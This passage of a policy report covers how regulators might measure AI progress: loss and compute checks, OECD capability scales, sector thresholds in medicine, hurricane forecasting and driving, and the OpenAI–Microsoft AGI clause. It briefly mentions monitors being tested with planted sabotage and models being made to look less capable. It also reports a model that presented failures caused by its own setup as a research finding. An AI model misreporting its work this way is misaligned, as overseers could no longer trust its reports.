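An easy measure of oversight is the number of agents' actions that a monitor reviews, but this count provides little evidence of whether the monitor would notice sabotage. Testing that requires someone to plant sabotage for the monitor to find. METR planned to check the compute allocation, but the check did not take place.

### What a regulator could verify

Pretraining loss is the easiest of these measures to check independently. A regulator with access to a pretrained model could run its own secret text through it and calculate the loss without relying on the company's figures. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared set of texts for all the leading developers. Ivanov has already done something similar for open models, adjusting for differences in how they split text into tokens.

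Under a cap on training loss, a model passes if its loss is high enough, so the company would still have a motive to make the model look less capable than it is. The regulator would also need engineers who can read the training code and retrain a copy of the model to bring out hidden abilities. The same problem applies to Kaplan's capability score. A regulator can run the benchmarks itself, but it has to make sure that the model is performing at its full ability and that the software around it is good enough.

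How a company uses its compute is harder to check from outside. Chip deliveries and electricity bills can confirm roughly how much compute the company has, but a chip uses about as much power whether it is serving customers or training the company's next model. Sales records offer a partial check on the customers' share, since serving customers with 51% of a large company's compute should produce a lot of paid or recorded use. To check the rest, the regulator needs the company's logs, and someone independent has to confirm that they are complete. Under some customers' agreements, the company keeps no transcripts, so the auditor has less to examine.

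Measuring the share of research led by AI requires the most trust in the company. A regulator could ask its own experts to rate a random sample of projects, but the company would choose what counts as a project and supply the records. The figure is a useful indicator, and a sudden rise would justify a closer look, but it is too unreliable to serve as a legal limit.

Officials could limit the risk they judge each company to be creating, rather than a proxy such as training loss or compute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes this as ideal if a government does it well, because companies would have a reason to agree on safer algorithms even if those were ten times less efficient. But judging risk is subjective, and a malicious or incompetent government could abuse or mishandle this approach more easily than a numerical limit.

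All of these checks assume that the regulator knows which models exist. The model with the lowest loss on Anthropic's curve is one that the company uses internally and hasn't released. A cap on loss would have to require companies to declare such models, and access to a company's compute logs would be the most practical way to find any it hadn't declared.

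## The OECD's capability scales in nine domains

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, released its AI Capability Indicators on 3 June 2025. It designed them for governments that only want to follow AI's progress, such as an education ministry judging which skills will still be worth teaching in ten years. These governments need much less access to companies' models and records than a regulator that wants to limit AI development. The OECD also runs PISA, which tests 15-year-olds around the world, and the long-term aim, according to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, is "a PISA for AI".

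The OECD's AI Capability Indicators compare AI with people in nine domains. A change in rating has no automatic consequences, so officials can use the indicators without agreeing on what AGI is. In *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025), the OECD calls them a beta version and promises a full version after it has collected feedback and set up a procedure for updates. Its experts also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the release.

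### Nine domains and five levels

Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that computer scientists solved long ago, and at level 5 an AI system can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The levels in between describe qualitative steps, such as learning from experience, rather than test scores. The OECD's first ratings, from November 2024, placed AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

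| Domain | Rating | A system at that level | Example of a level 5 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | GPT-4o | Describe a video automatically |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | Learn a new social norm |
| Problem solving | 2 | Software that plans logistics | Resolve a conflict between people |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program | Write a memoir that becomes an international bestseller |
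| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Leading language models | Find a file from a vague description and email it |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Leading language models | Argue a legal case |
| Vision | 3 | Vision systems in high-end self-driving cars | Interpret changing traffic in real time |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in factories | Help someone get dressed |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots | Assist a disabled person at home |

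Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own thinking, including knowing what one doesn't know. Robotic intelligence is the ability to combine all the other abilities and act independently in the physical world.

Each rating describes the best system in that domain, so no single machine had all nine ratings. AlphaZero reached level 3 in creativity by finding surprising strategies, but it can't hold a conversation. Language models can hold one, but they typically reached only level 2 in creativity.

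The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for AGI. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), uses this as one version of AGI. Its version of superintelligence is above human level in seven domains and at human level in manipulation and robotic intelligence. The benchmark would have to require a single system to reach level 5 on every scale, because otherwise nine specialised systems could meet it collectively. It is stricter in one respect than Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain score, because it includes physical skills and theirs does not.

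Level 5 is much harder to reach in some domains than in others. In creativity, level 4 already matches the general population and level 5 requires matching world-class artists and inventors, so most people would fail this test of "human-level" intelligence. In metacognition, the OECD's level 5 example is the assistant that finds a file and emails it. Its level 1 example, a robot that must work out whether it can make a creamy soup for lactose-intolerant guests and how long that will take, sounds harder. The OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, and it plans to make the comparisons clearer.

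### Language and manipulation, level by level

At level 1 of the language scale, a system matches keywords in one language by following rules that people wrote, as early web search did. At level 2, it produces grammatical sentences and handles two forms of input or output, such as text and speech. The typical test is parsing, which means working out a sentence's grammatical structure. The OECD places Apple's assistant Siri at the low end of this level.

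A level 3 system reliably gets the meaning right, works in a variety of languages and shows some reasoning. Typical tests are essay scoring and text classification. A level 4 system also understands context, handles some languages with little written material, and can keep learning without a major redesign. The typical test is dialogue. A level 5 system captures tone and humour, can learn any language from a small sample, and learns continuously.

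The experts had plenty of evidence for this scale because thousands of language tests exist. They sampled half of the roughly 40 types of task that researchers use, looked at at least one major benchmark for each type, and matched the results to levels. These matches can change because researchers make the tests harder as AI improves.

The manipulation scale begins with a robot that moves cereal boxes from fixed positions in a warehouse into cases. At level 2, the objects can lie anywhere within a set area and some can be soft. A robot at this level can pick toy blocks off a table and put them in a container. A level 3 robot can handle moderate clutter and shiny or slippery surfaces, and could set a table. A level 4 robot can unload a dishwasher, though less efficiently than a person. A level 5 robot handles any object in any surroundings as well as a skilled human, which makes it suitable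 for search and rescue.

Here the experts found only 11 suitable benchmark tasks, which covered the lower levels, and none that tested level 4 or 5 comprehensively. If a company built a robot that could unload any dishwasher, the OECD would have no standard test to confirm it. Experts would have to judge from the available demonstrations and trials.

### How the experts chose the ratings

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists developed the scales over five years, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Where good tests were missing, the experts used competitions, studies of individual systems and their own judgement.

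The methods varied widely between domains. For vision, the authors examined 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half were at level 2, three were at level 4 and none was at level 5. The authors also surveyed computer scientists and asked ChatGPT to judge the state of the art. For knowledge and memory, they mostly inferred a system's abilities from its design.

The OECD gives two versions of the rule for awarding a level. In one chapter, a system must consistently show "most aspects" of the ability described, and in another it must show all of them. The difference affects the best-known rating, which put language models at level 3 in language. They met most of that level's requirements but reasoned poorly, invented facts and couldn't learn as they went along, so under the stricter rule they would have stayed at level 2. In problem solving, the experts kept them below level 3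 for similar faults.

The OECD also concedes that AI received no 1s, 4s or 5s partly because of how it built the scales. The experts put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what was still difficult for it at the upper ones. Nobody has established that the steps between levels are equal, so a 3 in vision and a 2 in manipulation don't show that vision is exactly one step ahead.

The scales can place the same fault at different levels. On the knowledge scale, AI doesn't stop inventing facts until level 5, but on the metacognition scale it can critically evaluate what it knows at level 3. The OECD says it may need to harmonise these levels in later versions.

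### Ratings from 2024 and the AI of 2026

The ratings were about seven months old when the OECD published them. It planned a first update for early 2026, but Hobbs and colleagues still used the 2024 figures that February. In June, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project page listed new work based on the indicators but no new ratings.

Some of the old ratings are now clearly too low. Level 3 in problem solving requires a system to solve mathematical or scientific problems described in everyday words. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, as Hobbs and colleagues note, and GPT-6 Astra solved almost all of FrontierMath's hardest problems in September 2026. These results make the old rating of 2 hard to justify. No mathematical result could justify a 4, however, because level 4 also requires a system to interpret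 social situations and identify the problems in them.

The OECD's example of level 3 metacognition is a robot that has to work out how to use an unfamiliar door handle. ARC Prize's games present a similar problem on a screen, and Astra's results in September support a rating of 3, at least for tasks on a computer. In November, models designed poor AI evaluations for METR, which is a reason not to give a much higher rating.

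The rating of 3 for creativity may still be right, but the reasoning behind it needs revising. The experts thought that language models could not produce anything substantially different from existing human knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematical breakthroughs OpenAI reported in November 2026.

The case for rating language at level 4 is mixed. Astra's performance in mathematics weakens the complaint about poor reasoning. But level 4 also covers languages with little written material, and Hobbs and colleagues cite 2025 research in which AI reasoned much worse in those languages. GPT-5's inability to store new memories also counts against a 4, though that result dates from 2025.

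There is less reason to revise the physical and social ratings. Using information up to October 2025, Hobbs and colleagues judged that people still outperform AI in physical tasks and in changing social situations. Their figures imply that AI could complete coding tasks of about two hours half the time, but that the equivalent length for tasks with a simulated robot arm was only about 90 seconds.

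In the paper's most pessimistic scenario, "Progress Stalls", AI in 2030 can manage coding tasks of about four hours. By September 2026, according to Huxiu's figures, Astra could already manage tasks three times as long.

### Matching the scales to a job

The OECD designed the scales mainly to compare AI with the demands of work. Experts decide which level a job requires in each domain and then measure how far AI falls short. They start from O*NET, an American database of the tasks and abilities involved in about 900 occupations.

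The OECD gives the example of a teacher who adapts lessons to pupils' different needs. It tentatively judges that this task requires level 5 in language and in social interaction, and level 4 in problem solving. The other six levels below are this report's illustrations, chosen from the scale descriptions to complete the profile of a secondary-school teacher.

| Domain | What the teacher has to do | Level needed | AI in 2024 | Shortfall |
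|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Explain things to pupils from different backgrounds | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Social interaction | Respond to pupils' emotions | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | Work out what is holding a pupil back | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Creativity | Adapt a lesson to suit the class | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Metacognition | Know when to ask a colleague or parent | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Knowledge and memory | Get to know each pupil over the year | 4 | 3 | 1 |
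| Vision | Tell a puzzled face from a bored one | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Manipulation | Hand out books and equipment | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Robotic intelligence | Move around a busy classroom | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 14 |

The largest shortfall is in social interaction, so an AI system that only got better at mathematics would come little closer to doing the job. The levels are easy to dispute, however. The OECD treats dressing a person as a level 5 task, so a teacher who has to help five-year-olds into their coats would need a 5 in manipulation instead of a 3.

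In May 2026 the OECD applied the method more widely in *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which introduces an AI Capability Gap index. A low number means that AI is close to having the abilities an occupation requires. According to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, the gap is 0.8 for office and administrative jobs, 5.8 for legal and educational jobs, and 6.4 for community and social services. The teacher's 14 isn't directly comparable, because it is based on one of the hardest parts of the job, while the OECD's index covers whole occupations.

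Wealth Professional also reports that if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, exposure would spread from clerical work to computing, finance and parts of management. If the index still relies on the 2024 ratings, as seems likely, some of that has probably happened already.

A machine may be unable to do a job even when the gap is zero. Billing clerks are at or near zero, but the index combines the best ratings from different systems. An employer would need one system, or several that work well together, with all the necessary abilities. A job can also require more than ability. A teacher is responsible for children's safety, and parents may want a person in the classroom even if a machine explains fractions well. The OECD proposes to ask people in each occupation whether society wants AI to do a task.

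Employers may also decide that a capable system is too expensive or too much trouble to introduce. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the OECD emphasises that the index does not predict job losses. The ILO, the United Nations agency for labour, gives the same warning about all such measures. According to the research brief *Workers' exposure to AI*, they show what machines could technically do, but not whether using them would be profitable.

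A more direct method is to test AI on samples of the work itself. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark of precisely specified digital tasks from 44 occupations, in which expert graders rated the leading AI system's work as good as or better than a person's 47.6% of the time. This kind of test requires fewer assumptions about abilities, but it leaves out physical work and the parts of a job that nobody can specify in advance.

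### Revising and using the indicators

The most serious practical problem with the scales is slow revision. In February 2026, a reader commenting on *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, a page on the European Commission's Futurium platform, pointed out that public institutions often take years to reform, while AI can change within months. The comment was about schools and hospitals, but it applies equally to the OECD.

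The OECD argues that human abilities change little, so the scales can stay the same while the ratings change. This is an advantage over a single benchmark such as ARC-AGI-3, which quickly became too easy, but only if someone updates the ratings. The OECD planned to survey experts monthly from 2026 to cover abilities that public tests miss, and expects to start developing new tests for the neglected levels in 2027.

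So far the OECD itself has been the main user of the indicators, for its job index and its scenarios for 2030. The scenarios also contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The European Union helped pay for the technical report (OECD, 2025), and an EU website on digital skills has published a summary by Bortolaso (2025), *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*.

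The OECD also recommends the indicators to officials who carry out the EU's AI Act, which requires them to monitor AI regularly. The indicators could help the Commission explain in plain language how AI is changing. But they would be a poor basis for deciding which developers have legal duties, because a company could challenge a rating that depends on whether a system must show "most" or "all" of an ability.

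## Medicine, weather forecasting and driving: thresholds set sector by sector

Most officials who decide what AI may do are responsible for one field, such as medicines or road safety. A general rating is of limited use to them because AI's capability is so uneven. Some of them have set workable limits in their own fields without defining AGI.

### Uneven results in 2026

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A world expert in the right specialty could typically solve one in about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each, while the weakest agent got 21. The physicists at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but then found that the errors were in their own solutions.

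All the problems could be solved by adapting a known method, but that is only the last stage of a physicist's work. Someone first has to find a question worth asking and turn it into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues say that agents lack "taste" in problems, dwell on details that people find uninteresting, and are bad at switching to an easier question when the original proves too hard. They base this on experience and conversations, and have no figures for it.

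*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a similar ability in another field. It gave models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. On 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it agreed 69% of the time.

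People find this kind of judgement hard too. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals, and Baig and colleagues raised this to 77% by keeping only the pairs where someone had a strong and confident preference. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought the models had too little chance to reason or look things up. The researchers and the models might both do better with more time.

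These two studies tested different models, so they don't show the strengths and weaknesses of a single system. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) come closer in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as data analysis and graphic design, and held the results to the standard they expect of colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

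The models did better at clearly defined tasks than at those requiring judgement. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of the newer models met the standard either. Epoch drops a task from the test once AI can do it, as it did with simple charts, so the average will understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

Results vary even more on broader tests of paid work. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, draws digital tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. The best system of 2025 at least matched professionals 47.6% of the time. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the best agent in October 2025 reached that standard on only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total. The freelance work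 includes architecture, animation and audio, and an agent has to deliver the finished product, which probably explains much of the gap.

Import AI (2026) reported that the best score on the freelance projects had risen to 16.1% by July 2026, although a chart in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in both tests are so self-contained that even a very high score would not mean AI could take over whole jobs.

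Models score low on other tests as well. In July, The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported that popular models scored below 25% when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested them on job tasks from more than 50 industries. In November, the best model scored 12% on a test that Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) describe in *GDPx*. The test covers 11 fields, including chip design and law. They left out government, real estate and insurance because they expect AI to earn its first trillion dollars elsewhere. This makes sense for an investor, but an insurance regulator can't use the result to judge how well AI does insurance work.

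The best model overall may not be the best in a given field. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra led the same test later in November but was weak at software engineering. Lee found a similar pattern for its predecessor in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

The management scholar Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI", meaning that it is almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer but still falls well behind in places (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). He adds that the gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors. A regulator therefore can't rely on a list of known faults and has to measure how a system performs at the work in question.

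### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Unlike renewing a prescription that a doctor has already decided on, issuing a new one requires a diagnosis.

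Supervision loosens in stages. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

How much these checks can reveal depends on how often the system makes mistakes. If it makes a mistake with a fraction *p* of patients, and the mistakes are independent, then:

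chance of at least one mistake among *n* patients = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True error rate | Chance of seeing at least one error in 100 patients | Chance in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% |

If the doctor finds no errors, the highest plausible error rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients. That is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. An error rate of 0.6% may be acceptable if the error is a cream that doesn't work, but not if it is a drug that could harm an unborn child. A dangerous mistake that affects one patient in a thousand would probably not show up in the first 500 cases, but it would affect 100 people if the system went on to treat 100,000.

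Comparing the system with doctors, who also make mistakes, takes more patients. Suppose doctors get 2% of such prescriptions wrong and the AI gets 4% wrong. A statistical test with a false-alarm rate of about 5% would detect the difference only 37% of the time with 100 patients, and about 85% of the time with 500. All these figures assume the reviewing doctor notices every mistake. If the doctor misses half of them, perhaps by trusting the system too much, a clean record over 500 patients rules out only error rates above 1.2%.

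The weekly sample is instead meant to detect whether the system gets worse, for instance after a software update. If a doctor checked 20 cases a week and the error rate rose to 5%, the doctor would need three weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

Results from the first 500 patients can show that the system doesn't make frequent errors, but they can't rule out rare, serious ones. The short list of treatments provides most of the protection against those. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends classifying uses of AI partly by whether people can reverse the errors, and a patient given the wrong cream can usually stop using it. If Utah extended the pilot to heart medicines, 500 patients would be far too few.

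### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, and it can measure their accuracy much more easily than Utah can measure a prescriber's. Every six hours during a storm, its forecasters predict the storm's position and wind speed up to five days ahead. Specialists later use satellite, aircraft and other data to reconstruct what the storm did. The error in a track forecast is the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions.

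The center calculates the same error for each computer model. It compares a model with the forecasters only on cases that both predicted, so leaving out difficult storms can't improve a model's average. It also compares each forecast with a simple statistical one based on the storm's current motion and the paths of past storms. A model that can't beat this baseline has no skill, even if its errors are small because the season's storms were easy to predict.

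The three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and the center ranks the model among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported that, up to 6 September, the model had predicted the paths of the 2026 season's storms more accurately than the official forecasts, with errors as much as 30% smaller at five days. It had matched the official forecasts of storm strength.

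The five-day figure is the least certain. A storm that lasts ten days produces about 40 forecasts, but specialists can check a five-day forecast only if the storm still exists five days later, so about half can't be checked. The rest aren't independent, because a model that is wrong about a storm on Monday will probably be wrong about it on Tuesday too. Lowry's data also end before the Atlantic season's usual peak, around 10 September.

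Forecasters see the AI's prediction before they issue their own, so the comparison does not fully separate people from machines. If forecasters follow the AI more closely, the official forecast will improve and the AI's lead will shrink, even though the AI is as good as before. Forecasters also avoid abrupt changes from one forecast to the next, which may make their forecasts somewhat less accurate but helps people who are planning an evacuation.

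Even so, a weather service could easily turn these measurements into a threshold. For example, it could let a model issue routine track forecasts once it had beaten the official ones for two full seasons, and withdraw that permission if it fell behind in a later season. Neither step would require a definition of intelligence. New storms provide test cases that no developer can train on in advance, and anyone can check the forecasts against the actual tracks within days.

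A good threshold would also have to count the worst misses. In October 2023, Hurricane Otis grew from a tropical storm into a category 5 hurricane in about a day and hit Acapulco with very little warning. A model could miss a storm like that and still have an excellent average score for the season.

### The six levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, published its levels of driving automation in 2014, which gave regulators a shared vocabulary before there were many self-driving cars. It has revised the levels several times since.

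| Level | Who drives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person, though the car may warn or brake in an emergency | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | A person, while the car controls either steering or speed | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | The car controls steering and speed, but a person must watch the road throughout | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| 3 | The car, in certain conditions, but a person must take over when it signals | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot |
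| 4 | The car, in certain conditions, and it can stop safely without help | Waymo's robotaxis |
| 5 | The car, anywhere a person could drive | No known example |

Engineers call the "certain conditions" the *operational design domain*: the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and areas for which the manufacturer designed the system. A shuttle that circles a campus at walking pace and a taxi that crosses San Francisco at night can both be level 4. A regulator needs to know both the level, which describes what the person in the car has to do, and the domain, which describes under what conditions that holds, because a car that is safe on a dry motorway may be dangerous in snow. General-purpose AI has no equivalent of the domain unless someone imposes one, as Utah did with its list of treatments.

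Several laws use the levels as thresholds. California requires a permit to test or deploy cars at levels 3 to 5 on public roads, but not at level 2. Since 2021, federal regulators have required companies to report certain crashes at level 2 and above. Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles relies more on the domain, because it permits them only in operating areas that the authorities have approved.

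The levels have a serious weakness as a legal test because a manufacturer assigns them according to what it designed the system to do, not how well the system does it. A level 4 car can drive worse than a level 2 car with an attentive person at the wheel. Manufacturers also have a reason to choose a low level. In correspondence that became public in 2021, Tesla told California officials that its city-driving feature was level 2, which kept it outside the permit system, while selling it as "Full Self-Driving".

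Level 3 has its own problem, because it depends on drivers being able to start paying attention again after they have stopped. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels about 360 metres in that time. The numbering also makes level 3 look like a natural step towards level 4, but Waymo skipped it because people were so bad at taking back control.

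Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it, rather than assigning it a level of automation. The government's safety principles under the Act must aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is closer to what the public cares about, but it is harder to prove that a vehicle meets it.

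Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of 3 used in the acne example, a company's cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. Less serious crashes are more common and give an answer sooner. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million miles than expected from human drivers in the same areas.

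### What a good sector indicator needs

The hurricane center's system works well mainly because it has a measured outcome that the developer doesn't control. Officials also need to know the outcome soon enough to act on it. They can check a track forecast within five days, but acne treatments often take weeks to work, and a patient who has a bad reaction may never tell the company. In the meantime, officials can use a quicker measure, such as whether a doctor agrees with the prescription, but this is only a proxy because the doctor can be wrong.

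An error rate means little without a human baseline for the same kind of case. Robotaxis that stay off motorways will have different crashes from the average driver, so comparing Waymo's figures with a national average would be useless. In Utah, the fairest baseline would come from dermatologists who treated similar patients without seeing the AI's answer. Other doctors would then judge both sets of prescriptions without knowing which came from the AI.

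The indicator also needs a stated scope, and the result should not count outside it. Success with 500 acne patients is not evidence about eczema. A new version of the software raises a similar problem, because the earlier results came from the old version. The regulator could require the company to run the new version on the stored cases before using it on patients, which would cost very little.

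Finally, regulators need to be able to restore earlier restrictions if results get worse. In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless taxis after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Officials could act quickly because Cruise needed a permit that carried conditions. Becker's describes Utah's stages in terms of numbers of patients. The stages would be safer if a set number of serious errors automatically restored the requirement for a doctor's prior approval. Xavier recommends "if-then" triggers of this kind, along with reviews every three or six months that cover near misses and changes to the model.

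### Risks that cross sectors

Xavier also raises the main difficulty with leaving AI to sector regulators. A general-purpose model is closer to infrastructure than to a product with one use, and companies can deploy it in many sectors. A health regulator might approve it for prescriptions and a transport regulator for scheduling trains, while neither checks whether it can help someone design a virus. If hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on one model, a single flaw could affect them all at once. Measuring error rates sector by sector would not warn regulators of either danger.

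Sector rules also apply only when someone uses AI for a regulated activity. They don't cover a model a company keeps for its own research, or one a criminal has stolen. The National Security Agency's classified tests of hacking ability address a danger that no medical or transport regulator could handle.

This is a good reason to add general rules, but not to replace the sector rules. A national AI agency could check a forecast no better than the hurricane center can, and a compute threshold can't be used to judge whether a cream suits a patient. A small set of triggers for dangerous abilities can cover what falls between the sectors. Sarma and colleagues want such triggers to be concrete and observable, and suggest reassessing plans when AI can complete several-week software projects without help, or when AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. The closest available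 figure for the second trigger is Anthropic's estimate of 26%, but that measures work that Claude "led", which may not count as "substantially automated".

Regulators can also share information across the two kinds of rule. If a hospital finds that a model invents drug interactions after an update, a bank that uses the same model should know about it that week. Sector regulators would need to record which model each approved product uses, so that when one product fails they can find the others that use the same model.

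## Profit, growth and jobs as measures of transformative AI

Sector regulators judge AI by its results in one field, while other definitions are based on a company's profits, world economic growth or employment. These definitions are closest to the idea of transformative AI, which is about effects on society. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft gave one of them legal force for several years.

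### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", as Willison recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). The deal excluded AGI, so Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved it. The Information, a technology news site, reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this at the time because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

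By 2025 Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, and AGI seemed less far-fetched than before. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it prematurely to leave or renegotiate their deal. The definition in OpenAI's charter gave Microsoft little protection because it didn't specify what counted as "most economically valuable work".

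Under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, AGI required systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion, according to documents that The Information described and Willison quotes. This profit test was added to the charter's test of ability, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so Microsoft could expect to keep its rights for years.

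In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that a panel of independent experts, rather than OpenAI, would have the final say on any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI (OpenAI, 2025). They didn't disclose who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. In February 2026 they stated jointly that the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. Two months later they amended the contract again, and OpenAI (2026) published the new terms.

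| Right or payment | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

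OpenAI wrote that the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but did not say outright that the clause had ended. Willison takes the wording to mean that it had, and The Decoder reported that the clause was gone. Greg Brockman's comment in September that the term no longer affected the Microsoft contract fits this reading.

The companies made the change about four months before GPT-6 Astra launched. Under the October terms, OpenAI could have declared AGI at the launch, and a panel with no published criteria would have had to settle a question that divided the field, with billions of dollars depending on the answer. Calendar dates and a cap on payments serve the same purpose without that dispute. They work here because each company needed to know how long it would pay or be paid. A legislature worried about dangerous models can't use a date instead, because nobody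 knows when such models will arrive.

### What a profit test gets wrong

The $100 billion test was a reasonable contract term, but it is much worse as a definition of AGI. Early investors wanted their return before they lost access to the technology, and the test measured whether they could get that return.

Used alone, the profit test would cover products that have nothing to do with general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues give the iPhone as an example. A narrow AI system could also pass, since a model that only designed obesity drugs and earned its company $10 billion a year would reach $100 billion in a decade. The charter's test of ability would exclude that model, but if that test is also applied, the profit test does not help identify AGI and can only delay the declaration.

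A $100 billion profit test would also miss systems that are far more capable. If five companies each built a model that could do almost any office job, and competition left each of them with $3 of profit on every $100 of sales, a company would need sales of about $3.3 trillion to make $100 billion. Customers would get most of the benefit through lower prices, and little of it would show up as profit. A developer that gave its model away might never pass the test. Neither might one that kept the model for its own research, which is the case that should worry a security agency most.

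The words "ability to generate" create another difficulty. If the test required OpenAI to have earned the money, it would not be met until years after the technology was built. If the test required only the ability to earn the money, someone would have to forecast OpenAI's prices, competitors and electricity costs, none of which is evidence of intelligence.

### Growth of 3%, 10% and 30%

Growth in the world economy fits the idea of a transformation better than profit does, because it includes the benefits that go to customers and other companies. METR lists 10% growth in world output among the economic definitions of AGI and traces it to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in February 2025. According to The Decoder, Nadella was doubtful in a podcast that month about companies claiming to have reached an AGI milestone. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced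 AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, sets a higher threshold, defining explosive growth as 30% a year.

The time an economy takes to double at a steady growth rate *g* is:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

| Growth a year | Doubling time | Size after ten years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 134 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 259 |
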